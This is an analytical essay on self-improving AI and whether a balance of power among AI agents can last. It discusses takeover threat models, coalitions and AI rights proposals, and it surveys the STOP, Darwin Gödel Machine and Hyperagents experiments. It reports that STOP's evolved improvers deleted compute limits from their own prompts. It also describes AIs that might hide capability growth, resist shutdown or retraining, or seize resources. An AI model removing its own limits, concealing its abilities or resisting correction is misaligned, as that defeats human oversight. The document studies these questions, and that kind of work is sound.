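# Self-Improving AI and the Balance of Power Among Agents

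## What it means for an AI to change how it improves

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps produce better versions of itself. Modest forms have existed for decades, and since about 2023 the companies that build the most advanced AI models have used those models to help make the next ones. This matters beyond engineering because many proposals for living safely with several powerful AI systems rely on a balance of power, in which each system, or each company or state that runs one, behaves acceptably because the others are strong enough to check it. That balance depends on its members' relative strength, which self-improvement can change.

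### Agents, capability, power and lead

An agent is an AI system, or a company or state using one, that pursues goals and can act on others. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, reserves it for a language model that runs in a loop, observing the results of its actions and choosing new ones until it reaches a stopping point. The wider sense is better for discussing a balance of power because a rival usually has to deal with a company together with its models, chips and staff.

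An agent's capability is which tasks it can do, how well and at what cost. There is no single agreed measure, but a common one is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, timed by how long they take a skilled person.

Power is an agent's ability to bring about results, including results that others resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists several things besides capability that an AI system acting on its own would need before it could do large-scale harm, including autonomy, access to outside systems and the ability to keep operating. It also treats intelligence and resources as separate matters. A model that can find flaws in any bank's software is highly capable, but it has very little power if it runs on a computer with no network connection and a person reads every output. A tax authority running thirty-year-old programs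 has a lot of power even though its software has little capability.

An agent that rewrites its own software initially increases its capability, but the rewrite doesn't supply chips, money, legal authority or allies. Evidence that capability is growing fast is therefore not enough to show that a self-improving agent will overpower the rest. That claim also requires evidence that the agent will turn its capability into power over other agents.

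A lead is how far one agent is ahead of the next, measured either as a ratio of capability or as a length of time. One measure can change while the other stays the same. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. A rival that stayed exactly one year behind would have trailed by a factor of about 22 in March 2025 and a factor of 8 in March 2026.

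### One spam filter, improved in three ways

An email spam filter is a familiar piece of software, and it can get better by quite different routes.

Engineers usually improve a spam filter themselves. They read complaints about missed spam, write a new rule, test it on a collection of old messages, and release it if the error rate falls. The pace depends on how many engineers there are and how skilled they are, and a better filter does not make them more skilled.

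Suppose the filter retrains itself every night. A program gathers the messages that users marked as junk, adjusts the filter's settings to fit them, tries the new version on a separate set of messages, and keeps it if it makes fewer mistakes. The improver is the part that produces changes, and the evaluator is the part that decides whether to keep them. The evaluator may be a test, a program, another model or a person. Both are fixed in this filter, so the program follows the same procedure on the thousandth night as on the first, however good the filter has become. Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that returns diminish quickly for software of this sort, because the early rounds pick up the easy gains.

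Finally, the filter could be built on a model that can write code and has permission to edit the nightly program. It might change which messages the program gathers, replace the adjustment method, or run the cycle every hour. Such an edit may not catch any more spam that night, but it affects every later round. The filter now has an editable improver, one that the system itself can rewrite. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". He excludes cases where a system only acquires more of what it already has. Buying extra memory, for example, makes a program faster but no better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster kind of memory would count.

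Letting an AI edit its own code is not enough to produce runaway growth, as one of Yampolskiy's examples shows. A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run, and some compilers also make the code faster. Yampolskiy suggests that such a compiler, applied to its own code, might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. Its methods for speeding up code stay the same throughout, so it soon runs out of places to use them.

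The spam filter is also limited because getting better at recognising junk mail may not make it any better at editing its improver, which takes skill at writing training programs. An AI's improvements help it improve further only if the ability that improves is also the one that does the improving. AI research comes much closer to meeting this condition, since a model that is good at programming and running experiments can work on the programs and experiments that produce its successor. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will improve at the narrow work of optimising AI while improving much less at other economically valuable tasks.

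As long as engineers control the evaluator, the test that scores the filter, "better" still means what they meant by it, even if the filter can edit its improver. If the filter can also edit the test, it can raise its score by dropping the hard messages from the test set. Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction near this point, between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Programmers have already built agents that rewrite their own code, but nearly all the work in the survey is bounded self-refinement.

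### When the "self" is an organisation

The word "self" is hard to take literally, because little of the original code may be left after several rounds of rewriting. Yampolskiy asks what "self" would then refer to, and half-seriously proposes the term "recursive source-code improvement" instead. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals.

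*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines self-improvement more broadly, as a property of a whole research and development system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computers and evaluation procedures as well as the models. Anthropic's account of its own work fits this definition. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, and it could run a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people. People still chose most of the goals. The company then trains a new model, which takes over part of the work, and the cycle starts again. Research organisations have always been free to change how they do research, but now a growing part of the system doing the improving is software, which the company can copy and replace with each generation.

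People can have different roles in such a loop. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide on release, and closed loops without human review. Loops that include people can also be powerful. Burtsev defines operational closure as the share of a potential research gain that survives the whole pipeline and reaches the next system. This share can be high in a laboratory with many people if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. It can be low in a fully autonomous workflow if most of the output fails evaluation.

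Yampolskiy would object to calling the mixed case self-improvement, because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. That is a fair point about the word, but Burtsev's boundary is more useful for studying a balance of power. Competitors have to reckon with how fast the whole organisation advances, regardless of who inside it did the work.

### From Good's machine to a disputed term

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention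 people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together, which reasonably describes how AI companies work in 2026.

His claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on a premise he did not state. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it in 2010 as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues show how an explosion can fail to happen if this premise is false. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or the self-improvement loop may run short of something that intelligence alone does not provide, such as chips for experiments.

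The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and perhaps coining it, in writings from 2001 onwards. Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* of 1 December 2008, he argued that a process capable of improving other processes should either stall or take off abruptly once applied to itself, and that steady progress on a human scale was extremely unlikely. The loops that AI companies now run have so far sped up research without stalling or taking off abruptly, but they are not yet a clean test of his claim because they depend on people and chip supplies.

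Writers today use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three senses. Researchers at METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, others only to fully autonomous development, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Usage also shifts from month to month. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, while in June Favaro and Clark reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. According to the chronology in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), Clark himself used both a "maximalist" sense that month, which matches his essay with Favaro, and a "prosaic" sense, meaning a compounding speedup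 in the productivity of AI laboratories.

These definitions differ in kind rather than degree. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on the definition. AI has long involved some kind of feedback, but full automation had not arrived when Anthropic published its essay. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

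In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in an AI system's ability helps produce the next. This sense is the most useful for judging a balance of power because it leaves open how strong the process is and whether people take part in it.

### Why a balance today says little about tomorrow

Suppose two agents have equal capability and each doubles it every year. An inspector who compares them finds a tie, which would last if both rates were fixed. But if one agent reworks its improver so that its capability doubles every six months, after two years it will have grown sixteenfold and the other fourfold. The inspector could not have predicted this from the original comparison. Measuring speed as well as level is not enough, because Burtsev's model implies that plenty of chips and staff can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and that a system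 can start to amplify its own gains before any acceleration is visible. Reworking the improver might also achieve nothing, as with the compiler. The inspector therefore needs to know how much each agent can change its own rate of growth, which is much harder to observe than a test score.

The first step in judging a particular balance of power is to check whether the argument for it assumes parity, meaning that no agent becomes much more powerful than the others, or than the others combined. If it does, the next step is to establish what the system can change about itself and who controls the evaluator. After that, the question is whether a lead would grow or shrink, which depends on how much each gain speeds up further research and how quickly rivals copy, buy or steal it. Measurements of the actual pace of AI research can test the answer. A growing lead in capability must still turn into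 power, so it also matters whether the lead would let its holder dominate everyone else. Even then, the agents might hold back or strike a bargain, as long as the side that expects to grow stronger can bind itself to keep the terms. The last step is to choose a remedy. People or other agents can check each change before the system adopts it, or rules can slow the leader or help its rivals keep up. The choice depends on the earlier answers. For example, careful review of code changes will do little about a lead that comes from owning most of the chips.

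## Find the assumption of rough equality in the argument

Balance arguments rarely state the assumption of rough equality. It tends to be implied by a phrase such as "the others would stop it". A reader can find it by identifying who might misbehave, who would stop them and how, and who ends up safer as a result. The reader can then imagine one agent becoming twice or ten times as strong while the others stay the same, and ask whether the others could still do their part.

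The assumption of rough equality can take two forms. Pairwise parity means that no agent is much stronger than any other, so each could hold off any other without help. Collective parity means only that no agent is stronger than all the others combined. An AI three times as strong as its nearest rival breaks pairwise parity, but in a field of ten it may still be much weaker than the other nine combined. Some arguments need neither form and depend instead on the weaker side being able to hurt or help the stronger one.

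### Hobbes and Hume on strength

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal by nature. He knew that some are stronger or quicker than others, but argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.

This equality leads to conflict, because people with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, and two who want the same thing become enemies. Each then does best to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left can threaten him. They can escape this conflict if each gives up the right to do whatever he likes, provided the others do the same and a common power punishes anyone who breaks the deal. Equality gives everyone a reason to accept those terms, because nobody can count on winning by force.

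Hobbes's two ways of killing the strongest person require different amounts of equality. Joining with others works if the group together can match that person's strength. A secret plot requires only that one weak person can kill the strongest, which is possible because everyone sleeps. An AI that runs as copies in several data centres might not have that weakness, since destroying one copy leaves the rest. In that case, a coalition would be the only check left. Hobbes accepted what follows if a coalition fails too, writing later in the book that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

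In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered the same situation from the weaker side. He imagined creatures who live among people and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humane people would treat them gently, but would not owe them justice or have to respect any claim they made to property. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to the parties who keep them. His view requires much less than equality, because the weaker party needs only enough strength to make others worse off for mistreating it, and without that strength it depends on their kindness.

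### What a coalition can and cannot do

If three agents have power of 40, 35 and 25, any two of them together outweigh the third. Even the two weakest have a combined 60 against the strongest agent's 40. But if the strongest doubles its power to 80 while the others stay the same, it holds 57 per cent of the total, and the other two can no longer outweigh it. They lose their advantage once it has grown by 50 per cent, when its power equals theirs combined.

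The more agents there are, the further ahead one can be before it matches the rest combined. With ten agents, nine of them equal, the leader would have to be nine times as strong as any other. That margin is large if relative power stays fixed, but much smaller if one agent grows faster. Suppose, for simplicity, that power keeps pace with capability, and take the two growth rates from the previous section, doubling every six months and doubling every year. In the three-agent case, a leader growing at the faster rate overtakes the other two combined after about seven months. If it starts as one of ten equals, it still overtakes the other nine combined, but only after a little over three years.

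The arithmetic also assumes that agents can add their power together, a condition people tend to leave out. Suppose a coalition loses a fifth of its strength to disagreement, delay and incompatible systems. The agents with 35 and 25 then have a combined strength of 48, and a leader that has grown from 40 to 50 can beat them with only 45 per cent of the total power. Some abilities hardly add up at all. Ten agents that each lack the skill to find a flaw in their own software may not find it by working together, and a leader that does find it can use it against all ten. The leader may also consist of copies that share goals and pass information to one another far faster than separate organisations can.

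Copying also weakens the check in another way. A person who wants great power has to recruit other people, who then have a chance to notice and refuse. An AI that can copy itself needs hardware and electricity instead. It may still have to get these from somebody, so control over chips could replace recruitment as the point where others can object.

A coalition must also form in time, and against the right agent. The agents with 35 and 25 can together restrain the one with 40, but the agents with 40 and 25 can also crush the one with 35. The weakest agent might reasonably prefer to join the leader, especially if the leader offers it a generous share. European colonial powers often recruited local allies against local rivals and then left those allies out of the settlement. The three-agent example shows only that each agent is vulnerable to the other two. To conclude that the smaller two will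 combine against the strongest, one must also assume that they fear its future growth more than they value what it offers today.

Finally, the other agents have to notice the leader's growth. The leader can hide an advance or persuade them that they are about to catch up. They may also miss a change to its improver until the margin is gone.

### Checks among institutions and voluntary cooperation

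Constitutions deal with inequality through their design. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that each branch of government needs the means and the motive to resist the others. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he proposed splitting it into two chambers and strengthening the executive. This comes close to pairwise parity, but only in the power to block. A court has no army, but it can stop a president if officials and soldiers obey its rulings. The formal powers therefore depend on collective parity, meaning that no branch can overpower everyone whose cooperation it needs.

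Constitutional checks hold because no branch can rewrite its own powers alone. A legislature that could amend the constitution by simple majority, at any time and without the courts, would be much like an AI system that can edit the process by which it improves itself. Anyone who cites constitutional checks as a model for AI should therefore ask what would serve as the amendment procedure.

*Welcome New Players*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, applies the constitutional model to AIs. It argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, a network in which people and institutions with different goals make requests of one another and mostly deal voluntarily. New AIs could join this network as further specialists. Nobody would have to get the AIs' goals exactly right, because an AI that wants more resources does little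 harm if it can get them only by offering others something they want. The combined activity of all the other participants would hold each one in check.

Voluntary dealing is a Schelling point, a rule that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Foresight Institute warns that it can break down if one entity grows until "the rest of the world is not much bigger". The others must therefore be much stronger than the leader collectively, not just equal to it, because trust starts to fail when they begin to plan for a world in which the leader no longer needs their consent. If a state with nuclear weapons believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. The expectation of dominance can therefore upset the balance while the leader is still weaker than the rest.

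*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post in favour of similar arrangements, concedes that a world of many AIs would live with a continuing risk of takeover attempts. The balance would have to survive every attempt, and if one attempt a year had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded within a century would be about 63 per cent. The post responds that putting a single organisation in charge has serious dangers too, including corruption, permanent commitment to one set of values, and rivals who strike before the takeover is complete. These dangers are a good reason to prefer a balance where one is available, but they are not evidence of how long it would last.

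### A population of many AIs

In a more ambitious version, many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long time without any of them taking over. Much of its appeal is that people can survive mistakes. If the first very capable AI has bad goals, people can learn from it and do better with the second and third. Meanwhile, the other AIs can contain it, much as a society contains its criminals, provided that attack is not much easier than defence. A company that finishes a few months behind the leader loses little more than some customers.

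One reason to expect rough equality among agents to last is that, to break away, a leader must double its capability many times before its rivals reach the same stage. If training each successor takes three to six months and the rivals are half a year behind, the leader completes only one or two rounds in that time. Another reason is that rivals can ally against a leader. In strategy video games such as *Civilization*, a person playing against computer-run empires usually grows faster and faster, because land brings population and science, which bring armies and more land. Human opponents can see where this strategy leads, so they tend to form an alliance against that player.

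The assumption that the AIs are "roughly equivalent" is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The leader may be far stronger than any one rival, as long as the rivals together can match it and can recognise when its lead is compounding. But this must remain true while every AI improves itself, and one failure would be enough to end the balance. Even if parity holds, an AI that spends part of its effort on human welfare may grow more slowly than one that spends nothing on it, so competition among equals could gradually favour the AIs that care least about people.

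Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, use a thought experiment to argue for having many superintelligences rather than one. Suppose that each new advanced AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good result. If many survive, about ten per cent of them will be aligned. That seems better, for two reasons. A critical mass of aligned AIs might protect people even if most AIs are not aligned. Even if they could not, humans might still matter as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do in international politics.

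The reasoning uses the law of large numbers to predict how many AIs will be aligned, but people's safety depends on how much power the aligned ones have. Suppose each of a hundred AIs has a one in ten chance of being aligned, and one of them holds half of all power while the other 99 share the rest equally. If the most powerful AI is aligned, the aligned AIs together hold about 55 per cent of the power. If it is not, they hold about 5 per cent. The average is still ten per cent, but the outcome again depends mostly on whether one AI is aligned. The law also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers train most of the AIs by the same method, one flaw in that method may appear in nearly all of them, and a population of a million could then be little safer than a single AI.

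A secure 10 per cent of the power protects people only if the other 90 per cent is divided. A bloc with 10 per cent can decide a contest between two rivals with 45 per cent each, but it cannot stop a rival with 60 per cent. The thought experiment therefore needs power to be spread widely enough that no hostile agent or alliance outweighs everyone else, though the agents need not be equally powerful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that many well-matched AIs might fight for a long time, with humanity as a civilian casualty, and they prefer the many-AI outcome only tentatively. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model is about whether the first AI could attack before the second was able to defend itself, which belongs to the later question of dominance.

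### Law and trade between unequal partners

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a legal argument that might seem to avoid the problem of strength. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is one of the two philosophers behind the ten-per-cent case. Under present law, they point out, an AI is its maker's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI with such goals has good reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, but both lose heavily if both try. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injury, which companies already have.

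Contracts help because many small deals can add up to more than a victory is worth. In the article's simplest set of payoffs, an agent that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 10 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Each round of contracts that both sides honour gives each side 4, so three rounds give 12, more than the 10 from a successful attack. Peace is still not guaranteed, because an agent that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, would show that humans intend to cooperate.

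Their model has only two players, humans and AIs, so there is no third party to form a coalition with, and pairwise and collective parity are the same. They defend this simplification by arguing that copies of one AI with the same goals would act as a single decision-maker, and that the first human-level AI might draw investment away from any others.

The argument can hold even when one player is much stronger than the other, as long as fighting stays destructive or trade stays valuable. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, which leaves 20 per cent to share if they make a deal instead. If the AI had a nine-in-ten chance of victory, it could expect 72 per cent and humans 8, which still leaves 20 per cent to share. Humans would get worse terms, but the AI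 would still have a reason to prefer a deal. That reason disappears if the AI can win for certain and destroy nothing, because war then gives it everything.

Trade can stay valuable even when one side is better at every task. A lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars of work, so she gains by paying a slower accountant 300 dollars to do it. A superhuman AI might hire people for the same reason, to keep its best resources for the work it values most. But this depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, which people do not need to live, it can pay people to do work that would otherwise use chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that if it is short of energy, which people do need, its incentive would be to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

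They therefore limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, a wide range between systems that people can reliably control and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. An AI that improves itself can move above that range, so they would deny AIs any right to self-improvement. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy, because an AI could use it to hide the development of new abilities. An expected shift in power also undermines promises made before it, a bargaining problem that a later section covers. The legal argument can therefore hold despite considerable inequality today, but only if somebody can enforce a limit on the growth of AIs' power.

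*Against Coercion* (2026) gives law a more direct role in keeping the peace among AIs. It would grant each AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would support this arrangement because it protects them from one another as well as from people, and that the security it offers would keep any single AI from attempting to dominate. The arrangement works only if the other AIs together can match the strongest one, because a court order against that AI has force only if the others can carry it out. Secure ownership could even entrench a lead, since it would protect the leader's computing power along with everyone else's.

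### Whom the balance protects

Even if property rights and courts kept a balance among AIs, people would not necessarily be safe. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a city where real mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions, perhaps by running across a board with the options written on it. The human residents must obey. It is easy to predict that the humans would before long hold nearly all the power, even though nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end.

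An AI that robbed people might not frighten other AIs into refusing to deal with it, because they might not see it as a thief. The supplement compares this to a farmer taking eggs from his own hen, which nobody calls theft. AIs could consistently respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as human law protects humans and gives animals only the protection humans choose. Humans would then be in the position of Hume's feeble creatures. AIs might also have less need of a general reputation for honesty. If two AIs can inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third that both trust, they can make reliable agreements in which people can't take part.

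The objection defeats any argument that infers that people will be safe just because AIs are at peace with each other. The arguments from the population of equals and from the legal order in *Against Coercion* both need a further premise. The ten-per-cent argument already has one, because it assumes that some of the AIs care about people. For the other two arguments, the main candidates are gains from trade and precedent.

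Mice have nothing to sell to a city government, but people might have something to sell to AIs as long as the conditions on scarce resources hold. Weaker parties sometimes keep their property because they have something to trade. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and Salib and Goldstein suggest that governments rarely tax such groups into ruin because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is useful for groups of people who can all hurt one another, but much weaker for partners as unequal as a superintelligence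 and a human.

The argument from precedent is that AIs would develop within institutions that already protect people, and would have reasons to leave those protections in place. Foresight Institute observes that humans, unlike other animals, have a chance to set the rules before the stronger party arrives. Self-improvement might strengthen the argument, because if any AI could fall behind, each has some reason to support a rule that protects the weak, since it may need that rule later.

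How well precedent protects humans depends on how the AIs would classify them. If the AIs see all weaker parties as one class, robbing humans sets a precedent that threatens every AI that might be overtaken, but if they see humans as a separate class, it threatens none of them and the hen is the better comparison. Foresight Institute itself warns that AIs may out-cooperate people because they can make commitments that people cannot. Precedent is thus most useful while AIs still depend on human courts, suppliers and power stations. After that, trade is the stronger protection, as long as people can offer something that does not use up what the AIs are short of.

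## Establish what the system can change about itself

When an argument about the balance of power depends on agents being roughly equal, the next question is whether any of them can change its own rate of growth. The label "self-improving" isn't enough to tell, because researchers apply it to systems that only revise a single answer, to systems that retrain on their own output, and to a few that rewrite the program that does the rewriting. A reader needs to know which parts of itself a system can edit.

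Most of these systems have two layers. A language model reads, reasons and writes, using the weights it acquired in training. A scaffold of ordinary software assembles the model's prompts, gives it tools, stores notes between steps and sets how many attempts to make. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so researchers who build self-modifying systems have mostly left the weights alone and let the system edit its scaffold.

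### STOP, a program that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system with an editable improver. They hand-wrote a short program, the seed improver, that takes another program, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best. They then ran the seed improver on its own code. They scored each candidate improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced on a practice task, and used the best one as the improver for the next round.

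The practice task was to recover a hidden rule from strings of bits, some with wrong labels. Results on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of self-editing with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The researchers also tested one of the improved improvers on five tasks not used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five, by margins from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem.

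A self-improving system can remove any restriction written into the part of itself that it can edit. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on computing budget in the seed improver's prompt, and later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but not rewrite.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

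*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version relies on tests instead of proofs. It works in rounds, starting from one simple agent, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

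1. The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced so far.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and for agents that have produced few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent edits itself. A prompt written by the researchers has a model read the logs of the parent's attempts at test tasks and propose one new feature, and the parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
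4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

The lenient rule for keeping agents turned out to be useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

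Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, the share solved on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Ordinary edits let the agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single string instead of rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts and have a model choose among them.

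Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one component removed at a time. In one version, the original agent made every edit, even after the system had produced better agents. Scores rose early on, but the gains then tapered off. In the other version, the system had no archive and always built on its latest agent, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. Both versions ended with lower scores than the full system. The evolved agent also outperformed the starting agent when the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, solving 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks compared with 19 per cent.

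The Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore edit only part of its improver. The coding skill it uses to make edits can improve, but the prompt used to choose them stays as the researchers wrote it. The design also depends on the test tasks and the self-editing both being programming, an overlap that the spam filter lacked. The overlap is imperfect, since an agent that scores well may produce poor descendants. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is designed to correct for this by guiding its search with the performance of an agent's descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists as "clade-level metaproductivity".

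### Hyperagents make the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), from Meta and several universities, removed the fixed prompt. It combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in a single program that the meta agent can edit, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. The meta agent began with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The system kept the archive, the random choice of parents and the tests from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

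The group used four kinds of task. The first three were coding, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a given paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised on rewards for walking, but in the final test they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible, which takes jumping. The group held back the fourth, marking answers to olympiad mathematics problems, to see whether anything learned on the others would carry over.

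The extra freedom made little difference on coding, where Hyperagents went from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on Polyglot, a gain similar to the older system's. The gap between the two systems was large outside coding. The table gives median scores on unseen test tasks over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
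| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, so the score doesn't show that it was unable to judge papers. An agent that accepted nearly everything scored 0.49, so the real gain in judgement is closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71 than from 0 to 0.71. Still, the original meta agent usually failed to fix even the format in 100 rounds.

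The comparison with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is more informative. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but with five runs the difference was not statistically significant. The editable improver therefore seems to have done about as well as a fixed one that human engineers had adapted to the job, without needing their labour.

The meta agents made changes to themselves that a careful engineer might have made. Without being told to, they added a log of scores across generations and a memory file with diagnoses and plans. According to one entry, generation 55 judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but was too harsh, while generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94 per cent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The meta agent then wrote explicit grounds for rejection into the next version.

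### Does a learned way of improving carry over?

A log and a memory file ought to help with any task. To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the agent whose descendants had improved most from each of the five runs on papers and robots, and set it to work on mathematics marking. They froze each meta agent during the test so that only its existing skill would count, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better marker. They then measured the gain from the first marker's score to the best one's. The median gain was 0.630 for the meta agents from the Hyperagents runs, and zero for both the original meta agent and the improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

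This evidence had a gap because each transferred program contained a task agent as well as a meta agent, so the gain might have come from starting with a better task agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of published claims about self-improvement, raised this point in October. The November version of *Hyperagents* closes the gap by transferring the two parts separately. The meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.620, the task agent alone 0.100, and the two together 0.630. All five runs with only the new meta agent gained between 0.55 and 0.66, while runs that transferred neither part gained at most 0.13. This is good evidence that a system can learn a method of improvement that works on a task it has never seen.

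It is weaker evidence for runaway growth. The comparison gave each side the same number of rounds but not the same computing power, because an evolved agent can call the model more often within a round, up to a time limit. The advantage also faded. After the meta agents had rewritten themselves for 200 rounds, those that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all the researchers' settings. The learned improver reached roughly the same level sooner, and that head start could matter in a close race between rivals, but the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

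### What stayed fixed

Each of the three systems could edit some parts of itself and not others.

| Part | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Code that carries out edits | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to edit | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Evaluator and its tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Outer loop, which picks the version to build on | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in a side experiment |
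| Compute | Set number of rounds, capped model calls | Set number of rounds, time limits | Set number of rounds, time limits |

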